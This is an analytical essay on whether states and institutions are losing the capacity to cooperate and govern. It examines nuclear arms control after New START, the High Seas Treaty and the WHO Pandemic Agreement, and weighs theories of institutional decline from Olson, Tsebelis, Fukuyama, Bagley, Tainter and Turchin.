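The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) dealt with a harder problem, because nuclear weapons give their owner a great advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but they drafted much of the treaty together because neither wanted more nuclear states. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate disarmament in good faith.

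Members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare the records with what they find. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme that the usual checks had missed. The agency then drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places. States have to accept it separately, so adjustment was slower than under the Montreal Protocol.

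Enforcement was always the weakest part of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council, but a permanent member can veto the response. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Suppliers of nuclear technology have coordinated their export controls, which slows a secret programme even when the Council is divided.

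President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't fully explain why so few do, because American security guarantees also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own, and the weapons are difficult and expensive to make.

Some of the conditions that helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons remain. Nuclear material is still hard to produce and relatively easy to track, and no nuclear power openly favours more nuclear states. But Russia and the United States cooperate less, and some American allies now doubt that Washington would defend them. Force has also replaced inspection in at least one country, Iran. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

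### Nuclear arms control after New START

No treaty has limited the two largest nuclear arsenals, those of Russia and the United States, since New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Binding limits of some kind had existed for most of the time since the first such agreement in 1972.

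Verification had failed well before the treaty expired. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending the data the treaty required. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both sides nevertheless said they still respected the numerical limits.

Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump didn't take up the offer and called for a better treaty that would include China. American officials objected that New START left out China's growing arsenal and Russia's tactical weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Russia replied that a wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

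China has little reason to agree to equal reductions. It has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have over 5,000 each, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. Three powers also find it harder than two to agree on what is fair. Two rivals can both feel safe with equal arsenals, but if three states each had 1,550 warheads, each would face a combined 3,100 from the other two. If each insisted on matching the other two combined, all three could be satisfied only if none had any warheads.

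Talks on a replacement hadn't begun by late September, when the Kremlin said they should have started "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

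States have left other arms agreements. The United States withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Each decision had its own justification, but an agreement is less useful to its members if they expect others to leave when relations worsen.

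### The High Seas Treaty and the Pandemic Agreement

Two recent agreements are the best evidence against a general loss of this ability. One is the High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life in waters beyond any country's jurisdiction, nearly two-thirds of the ocean. Governments adopted it by consensus in June 2023 after nearly two decades of negotiation, and it entered into force on 17 January 2026, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Submits BBJN Treaty Ratification Instrument to UN*. The High Seas Alliance, which campaigns for the treaty, reports in *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026) that it reached that number in September, when Germany, Canada and Australia were among those joining.

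The treaty lets countries propose protected areas in international waters, and it requires environmental assessments of potentially harmful activities there. It also provides for sharing the benefits of marine genetic material, which companies may use in medicines. If the parties can't reach consensus, they can settle many questions by vote. According to allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP*, rules on sharing benefits need a three-quarters majority. A single government therefore can't block them.

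Most of the practical work is still ahead. The parties will hold their first conference in January 2027, where they must set up a secretariat and decide how to release funds. They will have limited power over some of the main threats to the sea, because other bodies regulate fishing, shipping and seabed mining. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *China's Xiamen joins the bid to host High Seas Treaty secretariat* (2026) that the United States hasn't ratified the treaty, and that an American subsidiary of a Canadian company has applied to Washington for rights to mine the international seabed, bypassing the UN body responsible for it.

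The Pandemic Agreement is less complete. The WHO's members adopted it on 20 May 2025 as a legally binding instrument, but they postponed its most disputed part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments developed from them. The WHO says countries must finish this annex before they can sign and ratify the agreement. They missed the May 2026 deadline and extended the talks by a year.

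Poorer countries fear that they will hand over virus samples and then be last to get vaccines. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20 percent of their production in a pandemic emergency, donating at least half of that. The annex must define "participating manufacturer". The African Group wants countries or regions to keep control of their samples and data, and to make companies sign contracts before using them, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post*.

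*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September countries were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories should take part. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a finished text. *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (Boursorama, 2026) reports that negotiators say they have made significant progress, and that three more rounds are planned before the new deadline of May 2027. The United States, home to many of the largest drug companies, left the WHO in January 2026, so even a finished agreement may cover much less of the world's vaccine production than its drafters wanted.

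### Lost ability, changed relations or harder problems

If states had lost a general ability to cooperate, agreements should fail even where great-power rivalry matters little. The High Seas Treaty is strong evidence against such a general loss, but it took almost twenty years to negotiate, and a treaty that slow would be little use against a fast-moving danger. The fall in the number of new treaties is weaker evidence of lost ability, because part of the fall occurred because existing treaties already cover many subjects and states now make some agreements informally.

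Harder problems explain more of the difficulty in reaching agreements on climate change and pandemics. The Montreal Protocol covered one family of chemicals that had affordable substitutes, while countries in the pandemic talks have to agree on how to divide scarce medicines between those that make them and those that don't. But states also reached difficult agreements in the past. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies when they agreed to the NPT and the first limits on their missiles, and the Vietnam War was still going on.

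Changed relations among the great powers best explain the failure of nuclear arms control. China's rise has made a lasting agreement harder to reach, but it didn't prevent Russia and the United States from extending limits they had already accepted. The decline in this field is absolute, because the two governments limited their nuclear weapons by agreement for decades and no longer do.

Poor relations between states may be easier to repair than a lost ability to make agreements. In November 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on intermediate-range missiles, and four years later the Soviet Union and the United States signed a treaty to eliminate them. They could do this partly because both still had people who knew how to negotiate and verify such a treaty. After six years without on-site inspections under New START, fewer officials have recent experience with inspections.

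## Why might institutions lose capacity as they age?

Many of the failures described so far have their own causes, but several theories attribute institutional decline to what stable societies gradually accumulate: interest groups, procedures, administrative complexity and people who can block decisions. Each addition makes further change slower or more expensive. If these theories are right, capacity should fall even when nobody attacks it, and the oldest democracies should be in the most trouble.

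### Interest groups in stable societies

The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known version of this argument in his 1982 book *The Rise and Decline of Nations*, where he called the condition institutional sclerosis. His argument follows from his earlier work on why people often fail to organise for a common benefit. Anyone can enjoy the results of a successful campaign without joining it, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Small groups can overcome this because their members notice who isn't contributing. Large groups usually have to offer members something extra, such as cheap insurance, or put pressure on people who stay out.

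Suppose a tariff on sugar brings five producers $20 million each and costs 100 million households $2 each. Together, the households lose twice as much as the producers gain, but no household will spend an afternoon fighting over $2, while each producer can afford a lobbyist.

The same logic discourages groups from campaigning for economic growth. If an organisation's members earn 1 percent of national income, they receive about 1 percent of the gain from a reform that makes the country richer, but they pay the full cost of campaigning for it. If they win a subsidy instead, they keep all of it and bear only 1 percent of the damage it does to the economy. The subsidy remains worthwhile until the damage reaches 100 times its value. Olson thought that "encompassing" organisations, which represent much of society, would behave better. An organisation whose members earn a third of national income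 loses out once the damage exceeds three times the value of the subsidy.

Olson expected interest groups to accumulate in stable societies, because even small ones take time to organise. They would then defend existing arrangements, making the economy slower to adopt new technologies and to move workers and money to where they were most useful. Wars and revolutions destroy such groups, so growth should be fastest in countries that have recently become stable after an upheaval. Constant upheaval doesn't help, since it keeps creating new opportunities to seek favours.

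Heckelman (2007), in *Explaining the Rain*, reviewed more than 50 works that tested Olson's theory and concluded that they generally supported it, though far from universally. Olson's own statistical evidence came from the American states, whose age he counted from statehood or, for the former Confederate states, from the end of the Civil War. He found that older states had more union members and slower growth. But Oates and Wallis, in *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?*, used data covering the whole twentieth century and found no convincing evidence that older states grew more slowly. Lane and Ersson (1986), in *Political Institutions, Public Policy and Economic Growth*, did find support for the theory among the OECD countries.

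Bischoff's *Model uncertainty, political learning, and institutions* examines each step of Olson's argument separately and reaches a less favourable verdict. Most studies find that countries with a long history of stability grow more slowly. But most of the studies that count interest groups find little or no relationship between the number of groups and growth. Whether stable countries have more groups depends on how researchers define stability. The evidence therefore supports the pattern Olson predicted fairly well, but not his explanation for it.

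One rival explanation is that countries recovering from war grow quickly because they are rebuilding. Greenspun (2009) points out in *How Rich Countries Die* that, in Olson's figures, income per head grew much faster in France and Germany than in the United States from the 1950s to the 1970s. Both had lost interest groups in the war, as Olson's theory requires, but they had also lost factories and railways. Since the 1990s the United States has generally grown faster than either, although its constitution is much older than theirs.

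Bischoff proposes another explanation, which doesn't depend on interest groups. Neither voters nor politicians fully understand the economy, so countries discover good policies by trying them. Parties' proposals depend heavily on their past proposals. When economic conditions change, the parties of a long-stable country start further from a suitable policy and more often fail to adjust.

Other evidence fits Olson's prediction badly. Kenworthy's *Economic growth* shows that growth rates in many rich, long-standing democracies have stayed remarkably constant for a century or more, when Olson's theory implies they should have fallen. Most studies that support Olson compare different countries, so they don't show any one country slowing down with age. Upheaval doesn't seem to help much either. Kretzler (2024) studied 116 countries from 1960 to 2019 and found that institutional instability was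 associated with slower growth over twenty-year periods, especially in poorer countries. This is only a partial test of Olson's theory, because he never claimed that continual instability was good for growth.

The growth of lobbying in Washington during the 1970s looks more like a response to new federal regulations than the slow accumulation Olson described. Fukuyama reports in *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest, 2013) that there were 175 registered lobbying firms in 1971 and 2,500 ten years later. The United States had already been politically stable for a century by 1971, so slow accumulation seems unlikely to explain such a sudden increase. The many regulations introduced in those years gave companies more to lobby about.

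Olson was mainly explaining economic growth, so even strong evidence for his theory would be indirect evidence about institutional capacity. A government can administer taxes and schools well during decades of slow growth. The theory applies most directly to a government's ability to correct its policies, because groups that profit from a policy will defend it after it has stopped being useful.

### Veto players

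Interest groups have more chances to stop a change when more people have to approve it. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, distinguished institutional veto players, which a constitution creates, from partisan ones, such as the parties in a coalition government. The United States has three institutional veto players: the president, the House and the Senate. Denmark has one chamber and no elected president, but its governments usually need the votes of several parties.

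Suppose a policy for regulating an industry can take any value from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (very strict regulation). Each veto player has a preferred value and accepts any proposal closer to that value than the current policy is. The current policy is 8, and the two veto players prefer 2 and 6. The player at 2 accepts anything below 8, and the player at 6 accepts anything between 4 and 8, so any value between 4 and 8 can replace the current policy.

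If a third veto player is added at 9, that player accepts only values between 8 and 10. The other two reject all of these, so the policy stays at 8 even though two of the three players want it lower.

An extra veto player doesn't always make change harder. A player added at 4 would accept anything between 0 and 8, which includes everything the player at 6 accepts, so the same proposals would still pass. The distance between players also matters. If the player at 6 moved to 7, only values between 6 and 8 could pass. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis derives the general rule that policy becomes more stable as veto players become more numerous or move further apart. He also tested the rule on labour laws in Western Europe and found that governments passed fewer significant ones when the parties in a coalition were further apart.

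This theory explains deadlock better than it explains ageing. Congress passes fewer major regulatory laws now than it did around 1970. The growing distance between the institutional veto players, as the parties have moved apart, can explain this decline, but their number can't, because the American constitution has had the same three since 1789. The American deadlock is therefore a result of polarisation acting on an old design, and it should ease if the parties move closer together again.

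Stable policy can also be an advantage. If a law needed the agreement of three veto players to pass, repealing it needs the same agreement, so companies and other countries can plan around it more easily than around a president's decision to join the Paris Agreement, which a later president can reverse alone.

The simple model also leaves out bargaining over other matters. The player at 9 might accept a policy of 7 in exchange for a new bridge in her district. Teles (2012), in *Kludgeocracy*, argues that American veto points therefore work more like toll booths than walls, because legislators demand something in return for letting a bill through. Obama's health insurance reform, for instance, had to pass through five congressional committees. Often legislators demand that an existing programme be left untouched, so Congress adds the new programme on top of the old one. The law passes, but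 the government becomes more complicated and harder to run, a kind of decline that counting laws would miss.

### Political decay and vetocracy

Political scientists first used the idea of political decay to describe countries with young institutions. Huntington (1965), in *Political Development and Political Decay*, argued that in much of the world people were entering politics faster than they were building organisations that could handle their demands. The capacity of institutions was therefore declining relative to the demands on them. Ten years later, he gave a similar account of the United States in *The Crisis of Democracy*.

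City Journal's *Is American Government in Decay?*, a review of Fukuyama's 2014 book on political decay, quotes his suggestion that the American state may be "too institutionalized". He describes two causes of decay in old institutions. People keep using rules and habits that suited earlier conditions, often because they can't imagine an alternative. Insiders who benefit from the existing arrangements also use their position to prevent reform.

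Insiders can capture a government without bribing anyone. In his American Interest essay, Fukuyama compares lobbying to an exchange of gifts. It is a crime for a lobbyist to demand a vote in return for a donation, but a lobbyist may legally donate and receive a favour later. Some political scientists have found that lobbying has no measurable effect on policy. Fukuyama thinks this implausible, given how much companies spend on lobbying. The spending is weak evidence, though, because rival lobbies might be afraid to stop even if their efforts cancel out.

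He also blames the large role of American courts. In the 1960s and 1970s Congress passed ambitious civil rights and environmental laws, but it didn't trust agencies to enforce them alone, so it made suing easier for private parties. By his figures, private enforcement suits rose from fewer than 100 a year in the late 1960s to more than 22,000 by the late 1990s. These suits gave power to people whom officials had ignored, beginning with Black Americans. They also gave opponents of a decision another chance to fight it after losing in the legislature.

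In the 1970s, for example, the port of Oakland in California planned to deepen its harbour for a new generation of container ships. It needed approval from several federal agencies and their state counterparts, and opponents challenged one plan after another for disposing of the toxic mud. There was no final plan until 1994, and the project cost many times the original estimate.

Fukuyama thinks distrust makes the problem worse over time. When an agency performs badly, Congress and the public demand more detailed rules, which leave officials less room for judgement, so the agency performs even worse. This resembles the loop between poor performance and shrinking budgets described earlier, but here an agency can lose capacity even while its budget grows.

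He calls the result a vetocracy, a system in which so many people can block decisions that majorities can rarely act. He argues that checks and balances, which the founders designed to prevent tyranny, produce this result when two evenly matched parties are far apart. His example is October 2013, when a minority in Congress caused a government shutdown and threatened a default on the national debt. In *Vetocracy and Climate Adaptation* (2022), he gave the same explanation for the failure of environmental legislation.

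Fukuyama mainly contrasts the United States with Britain. The British Treasury drafts the national budget under the cabinet's direction, and the House of Commons usually approves it within a week or two. An American budget spends months in committees, where members trade their support for changes. But a budget passed quickly isn't necessarily a good one, and the British have long argued about their country's decline even though it has few veto players. Denmark is among the best-governed countries in the world, though its governments have to bargain with other parties.

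The Dish's *What Broke The Government?* (2013) includes a related objection from the writer Andrew Sprung, who asked whether other rich democracies were any better equipped to deal with inequality and slow growth. If they are not, vetoes can't be the main reason the United States struggles with them. Autocratic rulers face few formal vetoes, yet the Bertelsmann index showed that most autocracies use their resources less efficiently than the average democracy. Vetocracy is thus a plausible explanation for why Congress can't pass major laws, but a weaker one for why governments fail in general.

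### The accumulation of procedure

Procedures can accumulate even if interest groups and veto players do not, because each procedure is added to address a real concern. *The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley 2019) describes how the rules that American agencies must follow before they act accumulated in this way.

| Period | New requirement | Worry it answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Agencies must give notice of proposed rules and invite comments | Officials had gained too much power during the New Deal and the war |
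| 1960s and 1970s | Courts make agencies disclose their evidence and answer all important comments | Companies might control the agencies that regulate them |
| 1966 and 1974 | Agencies must release records on request | Officials were working in secret |
| 1981 | The White House reviews the costs and benefits of major rules | Regulations were too expensive for industry |
| 1995 and 1996 | Agencies must consult state and local governments, study the effects on small businesses and report new rules to Congress | Agencies were imposing costs on others and escaping Congress's control |

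Both the left and the right contributed to this accumulation. Liberal lawyers in the 1970s wanted courts to make agencies enforce environmental laws, and conservatives supported the same court challenges because they feared overzealous officials. Bill Clinton, a Democrat, kept the White House review that Ronald Reagan had created. Bagley compares the result to sediment in a river, which can divert the current or dam it.

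Even if each safeguard is reasonable, together they can obstruct projects too much. Suppose a project needs 20 approvals and has a 97 percent chance of getting each one. If the approvals are independent, it has about a 54 percent chance of getting them all. With 40 approvals, the chance falls to about 30 percent. For a 90 percent chance of getting all 20, the project would need about a 99.5 percent chance of getting each one. But approvals are rarely independent, because a good project tends to pass most of its reviews. A refusal also often leads to a revised plan rather than a cancelled one, so the more likely result is delay, as in Oakland.

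Procedures also change what officials spend time learning. Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the civic technology group Code for America, helped California clear a backlog of unemployment claims in 2020. In her book *Recoding America*, she recalls a claims worker who kept calling himself the new guy because he had been there only 17 years. The rules had grown so complicated that 17 years had not been enough for him to master them. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, counts Pahlka among the liberals who have since taken up Bagley's argument.

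Teles is concerned with the complexity of programmes as well as the steps needed to approve them. He calls American government a "kludgeocracy" because it consists of so many kludges, a programmer's word for clumsy patches that work for the moment. He cites an official estimate that Americans spent 6.1 billion hours a year complying with the tax code's filing requirements. Complexity can also make failures harder to correct. Before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, several levels of government shared responsibility for the city's flood defences, and there was confusion about who was in charge of the levees.

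Kludges survive partly because they hide who benefits. A company that receives a government cheque may attract criticism, but few voters notice a special deduction in the tax code. Both parties have also used complexity to win voters who want public services but dislike big government. Republicans, for example, agreed to prescription-drug coverage for older people under George W. Bush on condition that private insurers ran it.

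Supporters of procedure have a strong reply. Their usual defence is that procedures make unelected officials more legitimate, protect agencies from capture by industry and let the public take part, according to a summary on Jotwell, a website where law professors review each other's work. Procedures can also prevent reckless deregulation. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the Reagan administration had not properly justified cancelling a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags. A government that could build a motorway through a neighbourhood without a hearing would have more capacity to act, but it would be less able to notice and correct its mistakes.

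Bagley accepts that procedures bring benefits, but argues that lawyers overrate how much procedures add to legitimacy and protection from capture. Strict procedures can even help industry, since large companies can afford to file long comments and lawsuits. He also denies that procedures are politically neutral just because they constrain liberal and conservative agencies alike. He argues that rules that make it harder for agencies to act favour whoever gains from leaving things as they are.

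He describes the choice of procedures as an optimisation problem. Suppose a proposed rule has a 5 percent chance of containing a mistake that would cost $100 million, so the expected loss is $5 million. Each review costs $1 million in delay and catches half of the remaining mistakes. The first review prevents an expected loss of $2.5 million and the second prevents $1.25 million, so both are worth having. The third prevents only $625,000, which is less than it costs. But anyone who assessed the third review without considering the other two would conclude that it was worth $2.5 million. Lawmakers who respond to one scandal at a time are likely to make this error.

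Nobody can do this calculation with real figures yet because, as Bagley admits, there is little good evidence on how most procedures affect efficiency, rights and accountability. The rising cost of American highways and the length of environmental reviews fit his account, but the evidence that agencies now take much longer to write rules is mixed. The evidence that procedures slow action is therefore stronger for construction than for regulation.

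### Complexity and diminishing returns

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter developed a much broader theory to explain why societies such as the Western Roman Empire collapsed. He starts from the idea that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, specialists, laws and armies that all need energy and other resources. Naked Capitalism's *Is a Tainter Style Collapse in Our Future?* (2011) summarizes his argument that greater complexity takes more resources per person, and that past a certain point each further investment in it yields less. Societies start with the solutions that work best and need the fewest resources, so later problems take more resources to solve.

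A society can live with diminishing returns until a crisis comes. As Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* explains, a state beyond the critical point responds by adding another layer of complexity that its people can't support, and peasants revolt or provinces break away. Tainter defines collapse as a rapid loss of complexity, and he doesn't think it is always bad, because smaller and simpler societies may be easier to maintain.

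This mechanism could produce absolute or relative decline. A government that spends more each year on coordination may still solve as many problems as before but have less in reserve for a new one. Tainter (2014), in *Complexity, problem-solving, sustainability and resilience*, considers such reserves essential to recovering from major challenges.

Tainter's theory is hard to test because it can explain both collapse and survival without predicting either. In *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies* (1996), he argued that complex systems eventually either find growing supplies of energy or collapse. On this account, if a complex society collapses, its returns must have fallen too far, and if it survives, it must have found enough energy.

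Evidence could refute the theory if researchers measured costs and benefits separately from survival. They might track how many staff and how much money a government needs to solve a defined kind of problem, such as forecasting a storm or processing a pension. Tainter would be wrong about modern government if results on many such tasks kept improving in proportion to the resources spent for several decades, without growing energy use. Hurricane forecasts have improved greatly as the system behind them became more complex, but the highway figures show the reverse. Americans also use less energy per person than in the 1970s, while producing about twice as much. This is evidence against Tainter, but it doesn't refute him, because part of the explanation is that other countries make more of the goods Americans buy.

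Garden Earth's *Is an increasing complexity a result of inevitable processes* questions whether complexity comes mainly from solving real problems. Teles's toll booths are a reason to share this doubt. If a tax exemption exists because a committee chairman demanded it, it may never have been worth its cost. Diminishing returns would then be the wrong explanation, and society would lose nothing by removing the exemption.

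### Old democracies that have adapted

Age alone doesn't seem to weaken institutions. Denmark, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland are among the world's older democracies, yet trust in parliament rose in all five, and they rank among the best-governed countries. Three of them also weren't invaded in the Second World War, so no conqueror broke up their interest groups.

Olson's point about encompassing organisations may explain part of this. Swedish unions have long represented most workers, so they would bear much of the cost of damaging the economy. Bischoff adds that some political institutions help stable countries adjust, and that most tests of Olson's theory have not accounted for them.

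Stable democracies have also cleared away old arrangements without a war or revolution. Britain curbed the power of its unions in the 1980s through ordinary legislation. After a banking crisis in the early 1990s, Sweden capped government spending and replaced its pension system, with the agreement of both government and opposition parties. Olson may still have been right that reform needs a shock, but the banking crisis was a much smaller one than he had in mind, and Sweden replaced a major programme instead of adding another on top of it.

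## What could wear capacity down from outside?

Several old democracies are doing well, although theories of ageing imply that all of them should be in trouble. According to other theories, institutions can lose capacity at any age because hostile parties block them, rival elites fight over them, politicians neglect them, or a government takes them apart. These pressures vary a lot between countries, so they may more easily explain why the United States has had problems that Denmark has avoided.

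### How sorted parties turn checks into deadlock

For much of the twentieth century, the American system of checks and balances stopped fewer laws than it does now, because the Democrats included many Southern conservatives and the Republicans many North-Eastern liberals. A majority could therefore usually find votes in the other party. Liberals and conservatives are now almost entirely in separate parties.

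Suppose a party has 53 senators and needs 60 votes to end a filibuster. If 15 of the 47 opposing senators are moderates, it has to win over about half of them. If only three are, it needs all three, plus four others who dislike the bill.

Close elections make compromise less attractive too. The political scientist Frances Lee found that majorities in both chambers of Congress have been about half as large since 1980 as they were between 1933 and 1980. A minority party that expects to win power soon may prefer to wait and pass its own version of a law.

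In the early 1990s the political scientist David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many landmark laws when different parties held Congress and the White House as when one party held both. Binder (2014), in *Polarized We Govern?*, argued that counting laws means little without also counting the problems Congress faced. For each two-year Congress, she took the issues that *The New York Times* discussed in at least four editorials and checked how many were still unresolved at the end. In the 2011–2012 Congress, 71 percent were unresolved, tying 1999–2000 for the highest share since 1947. Deadlock was more common when the parties were further apart and when the House and Senate disagreed with each other.

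Congress could still act quickly in a crisis. In 2001 and 2002 it dealt with all eight major issues that arose from the September 11 attacks, but it left almost half of the other major issues unresolved.

Binder's measure can overstate both Congress's successes and its failures. It counted a two-year highway law as a success, although Congress traditionally passed six-year ones, and it can count an unresolved issue, such as immigration, as a new failure in every Congress. The measure also relies on one newspaper's view of what Congress should be discussing.

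Lee herself thinks scholars exaggerate the deadlock. In *Congress as Problem Solver*, Curry and Lee (2026) find that Congress enacts at least as much legislation by volume as it did in the 1980s and 1990s. Measured by pages of legislation, the Congress of 2019 and 2020 was the most productive since 1947–48 (Roll Call 2022). Curry and Lee also tracked 312 majority-party priorities since 1985. The majority passed a law on 152 of them, but it did so without significant concessions to the minority in only 14 percent of those cases.

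The broad support for these laws is weak evidence against deadlock, because a deadlocked Congress passes only bills that both parties can accept. The volume of legislation is better evidence. But Binder found that the number of major issues also jumped in several Congresses after 2002, so Congress could be passing as much as before while leaving more issues unaddressed, which would be a relative decline.

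A study by Clare Brock and Daniel Mallinson of budgets and laws from 1948 to 2020 partly reconciles the two sides. As polarisation rose, Congress passed fewer laws, but those it passed made larger changes, according to Penn State's *Political polarization may slow legislation, make higher-stakes laws likelier*. A legislature like this can respond to an emergency but is badly suited to the small, regular corrections that most policies need.

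### Peter Turchin's theory of elite conflict

Structural-demographic theory traces political breakdown to pressures that build up over decades. The sociologist Jack Goldstone developed it in the early 1990s to explain revolutions in early modern states. Peter Turchin, who had studied animal populations as a biologist, later expressed it in equations and applied it to the United States.

In Turchin's account, political instability starts when wages fall behind economic growth. Employers and investors gain from cheap labour, so more people become rich or educated enough to want a position of power. The number of positions grows much more slowly. If the number of people competing for 100 posts doubles from 150 to 300, the number who miss out rises from 50 to 200. Turchin calls this surplus of candidates elite overproduction. Some of those who miss out turn against the system and recruit followers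 among people whose wages have stagnated.

His political stress index multiplies three quantities:

political stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

Mass mobilisation potential rises when typical wages fall relative to GDP per person, when more people live in cities, and when more people are in their twenties. Elite mobilisation potential rises when there are more elites per government post and when the average elite income falls relative to GDP per person. State fiscal distress is public debt as a share of GDP, multiplied by a measure of distrust in government. The index multiplies these three quantities, so if each rises by 50 percent, political stress becomes about 3.4 times as high.

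In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, Turchin predicted that instability would probably grow in the United States and Western Europe over the next decade. He pointed to stagnant wages, a surplus of people with advanced degrees and rising public debt. He also noted that American political violence had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak might be due around 2020. In 2020, before a mob stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, he and Andrey Korotayev reported that riots and anti-government demonstrations had increased sharply in the United States, Britain and several other Western European countries.

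This is a better record than most grand theories of history have, but it rests on one forecast. Turchin gave no probability and didn't say how much unrest would make the forecast correct. Three peaks are also too few to establish a cycle, and his data show no peak around 1820, when a fifty-year cycle should have one.

Historians tend to distrust the approach. Robert Darnton wrote in 1999 that most of them had abandoned the belief in general laws, and many think each upheaval has its own causes. A statistical objection is that several of the index's American components, such as debt and inequality, have risen together since about 1980, so almost any way of combining them would have pointed to trouble by 2020. Historical data is another problem. In 2021 *Nature* retracted a paper on religion and social complexity that Turchin had co-written, after critics showed that the team had treated missing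 records as evidence that a belief was absent. That paper didn't use the stress index, but applying the index to earlier centuries also depends on patchy records.

The theory is also less informative about capacity than about unrest. Debt and distrust are inputs to the index, so a high score partly depends on the state already being weak. Turchin's contribution on decline is the idea that disappointed elites may fight over institutions until nobody can use them, and the evidence for this is mostly historical.

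### Neglect and outsourcing

Politicians can weaken an agency just by ignoring it. In *Presidential Investment in the Administrative State*, Bednar and Lewis (2023) argue that American presidents have little reason to give most agencies more attention. Voters notice a tax cut but not a new computer system at the tax service, and the benefits of better management may arrive after the president has left office. Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

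Bednar and Lewis tested their argument by measuring how quickly the last four presidents nominated people to vacant posts that need Senate approval. At any given time, policy posts were 59 percent more likely than other posts to receive a nominee, and management posts were about a third less likely. Presidents were also slower to nominate people to agencies whose outlook differed from their own. Trump took an average of 384 days at the Environmental Protection Agency and 250 at the Department of Homeland Security, while Obama took 134 days at the EPA and 191 at Homeland Security.

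Slow nominations don't always mean neglect. A former Obama personnel official said that career officials often do the management jobs well while the posts are vacant. Presidents also filled posts sooner in agencies with less skilled staff, which suggests that they pay attention when failure looks likely.

Bednar and Lewis also used a 2020 survey of senior federal officials. More than half of respondents said the White House made little or no effort to ensure that their agency had what it needed. This evidence is weaker, because only 9 percent of those invited completed the survey and it covered a single presidency.

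If they are right, we would expect presidents to neglect agencies until a scandal forces them to act. The Obama administration largely neglected the Department of Veterans Affairs until a 2014 scandal over delays at its hospitals, and the department has grown a great deal since. Capacity should therefore vary between agencies and be weakest where the public hasn't yet noticed a problem.

Outsourcing can make neglect harder to reverse. An agency that pays a company to design its roads or software needs fewer engineers of its own. Once they leave, nobody there can tell a good bid from a bad one, and the agency may have to hire consultants to supervise its contractors. The economists Zachary Liscow, Will Nober and Cailin Slattery found that American states whose transport departments rely more on consultants pay more to resurface a mile of road. The cause is uncertain, since a department may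 hire consultants because it is already short of staff. Outsourcing does less harm when officials can easily check the result, as with office cleaning.

### Why breaking is quicker than building

An agency can replace staff who leave much faster than it can replace their experience. Suppose an agency has 1,000 employees with ten years' experience each. Half of them leave, and the agency replaces them the next day with beginners. It has as many staff as before, but their average experience has fallen to five years. Even if nobody else leaves, the average will take five years to return to ten.

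The next government also inherits legal obstacles. Sitaraman notes that the first Trump administration weakened many environmental protections by issuing new regulations. To undo them, Biden's agencies had to go through the slow process of writing regulations again.

Dismantling an agency also weakens the president who does it. Bednar (2025) argues in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* that presidents need both control over an agency and an agency with the expertise to act. A president who drives out experienced officials may gain obedience but lose the ability to get things done. Even repealing a regulation takes staff who can write a new one that will survive in court. This gives presidents a reason for restraint, but only if they want the agency to do something.

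Broken promises can do damage well beyond the agency that made them. The economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast studied England after the revolution of 1688. Lenders had reason to fear that earlier kings wouldn't repay them, but after the revolution Parliament controlled royal finances and the Crown couldn't easily default. Because lenders now believed its promises, the government could borrow enough to fight a long war with France, and its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697.

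A government has to pay more when companies doubt that later governments will keep its promises. Suppose a company will build a vaccine factory if the government promises to buy $120 million of vaccine. If the company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a later government will cancel the contract without compensation, the promise is worth only $96 million to it. The government would have to offer $150 million to make the deal as attractive as before.

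However, the damage may be limited to some kinds of promises. In 2011, a dispute in Congress over the debt limit led to the first downgrade of the United States' credit rating, yet interest rates on its bonds fell in the following weeks. Investors evidently still expected to be repaid. A university that has lost a federal research grant may reasonably be more cautious about relying on the government's promises.

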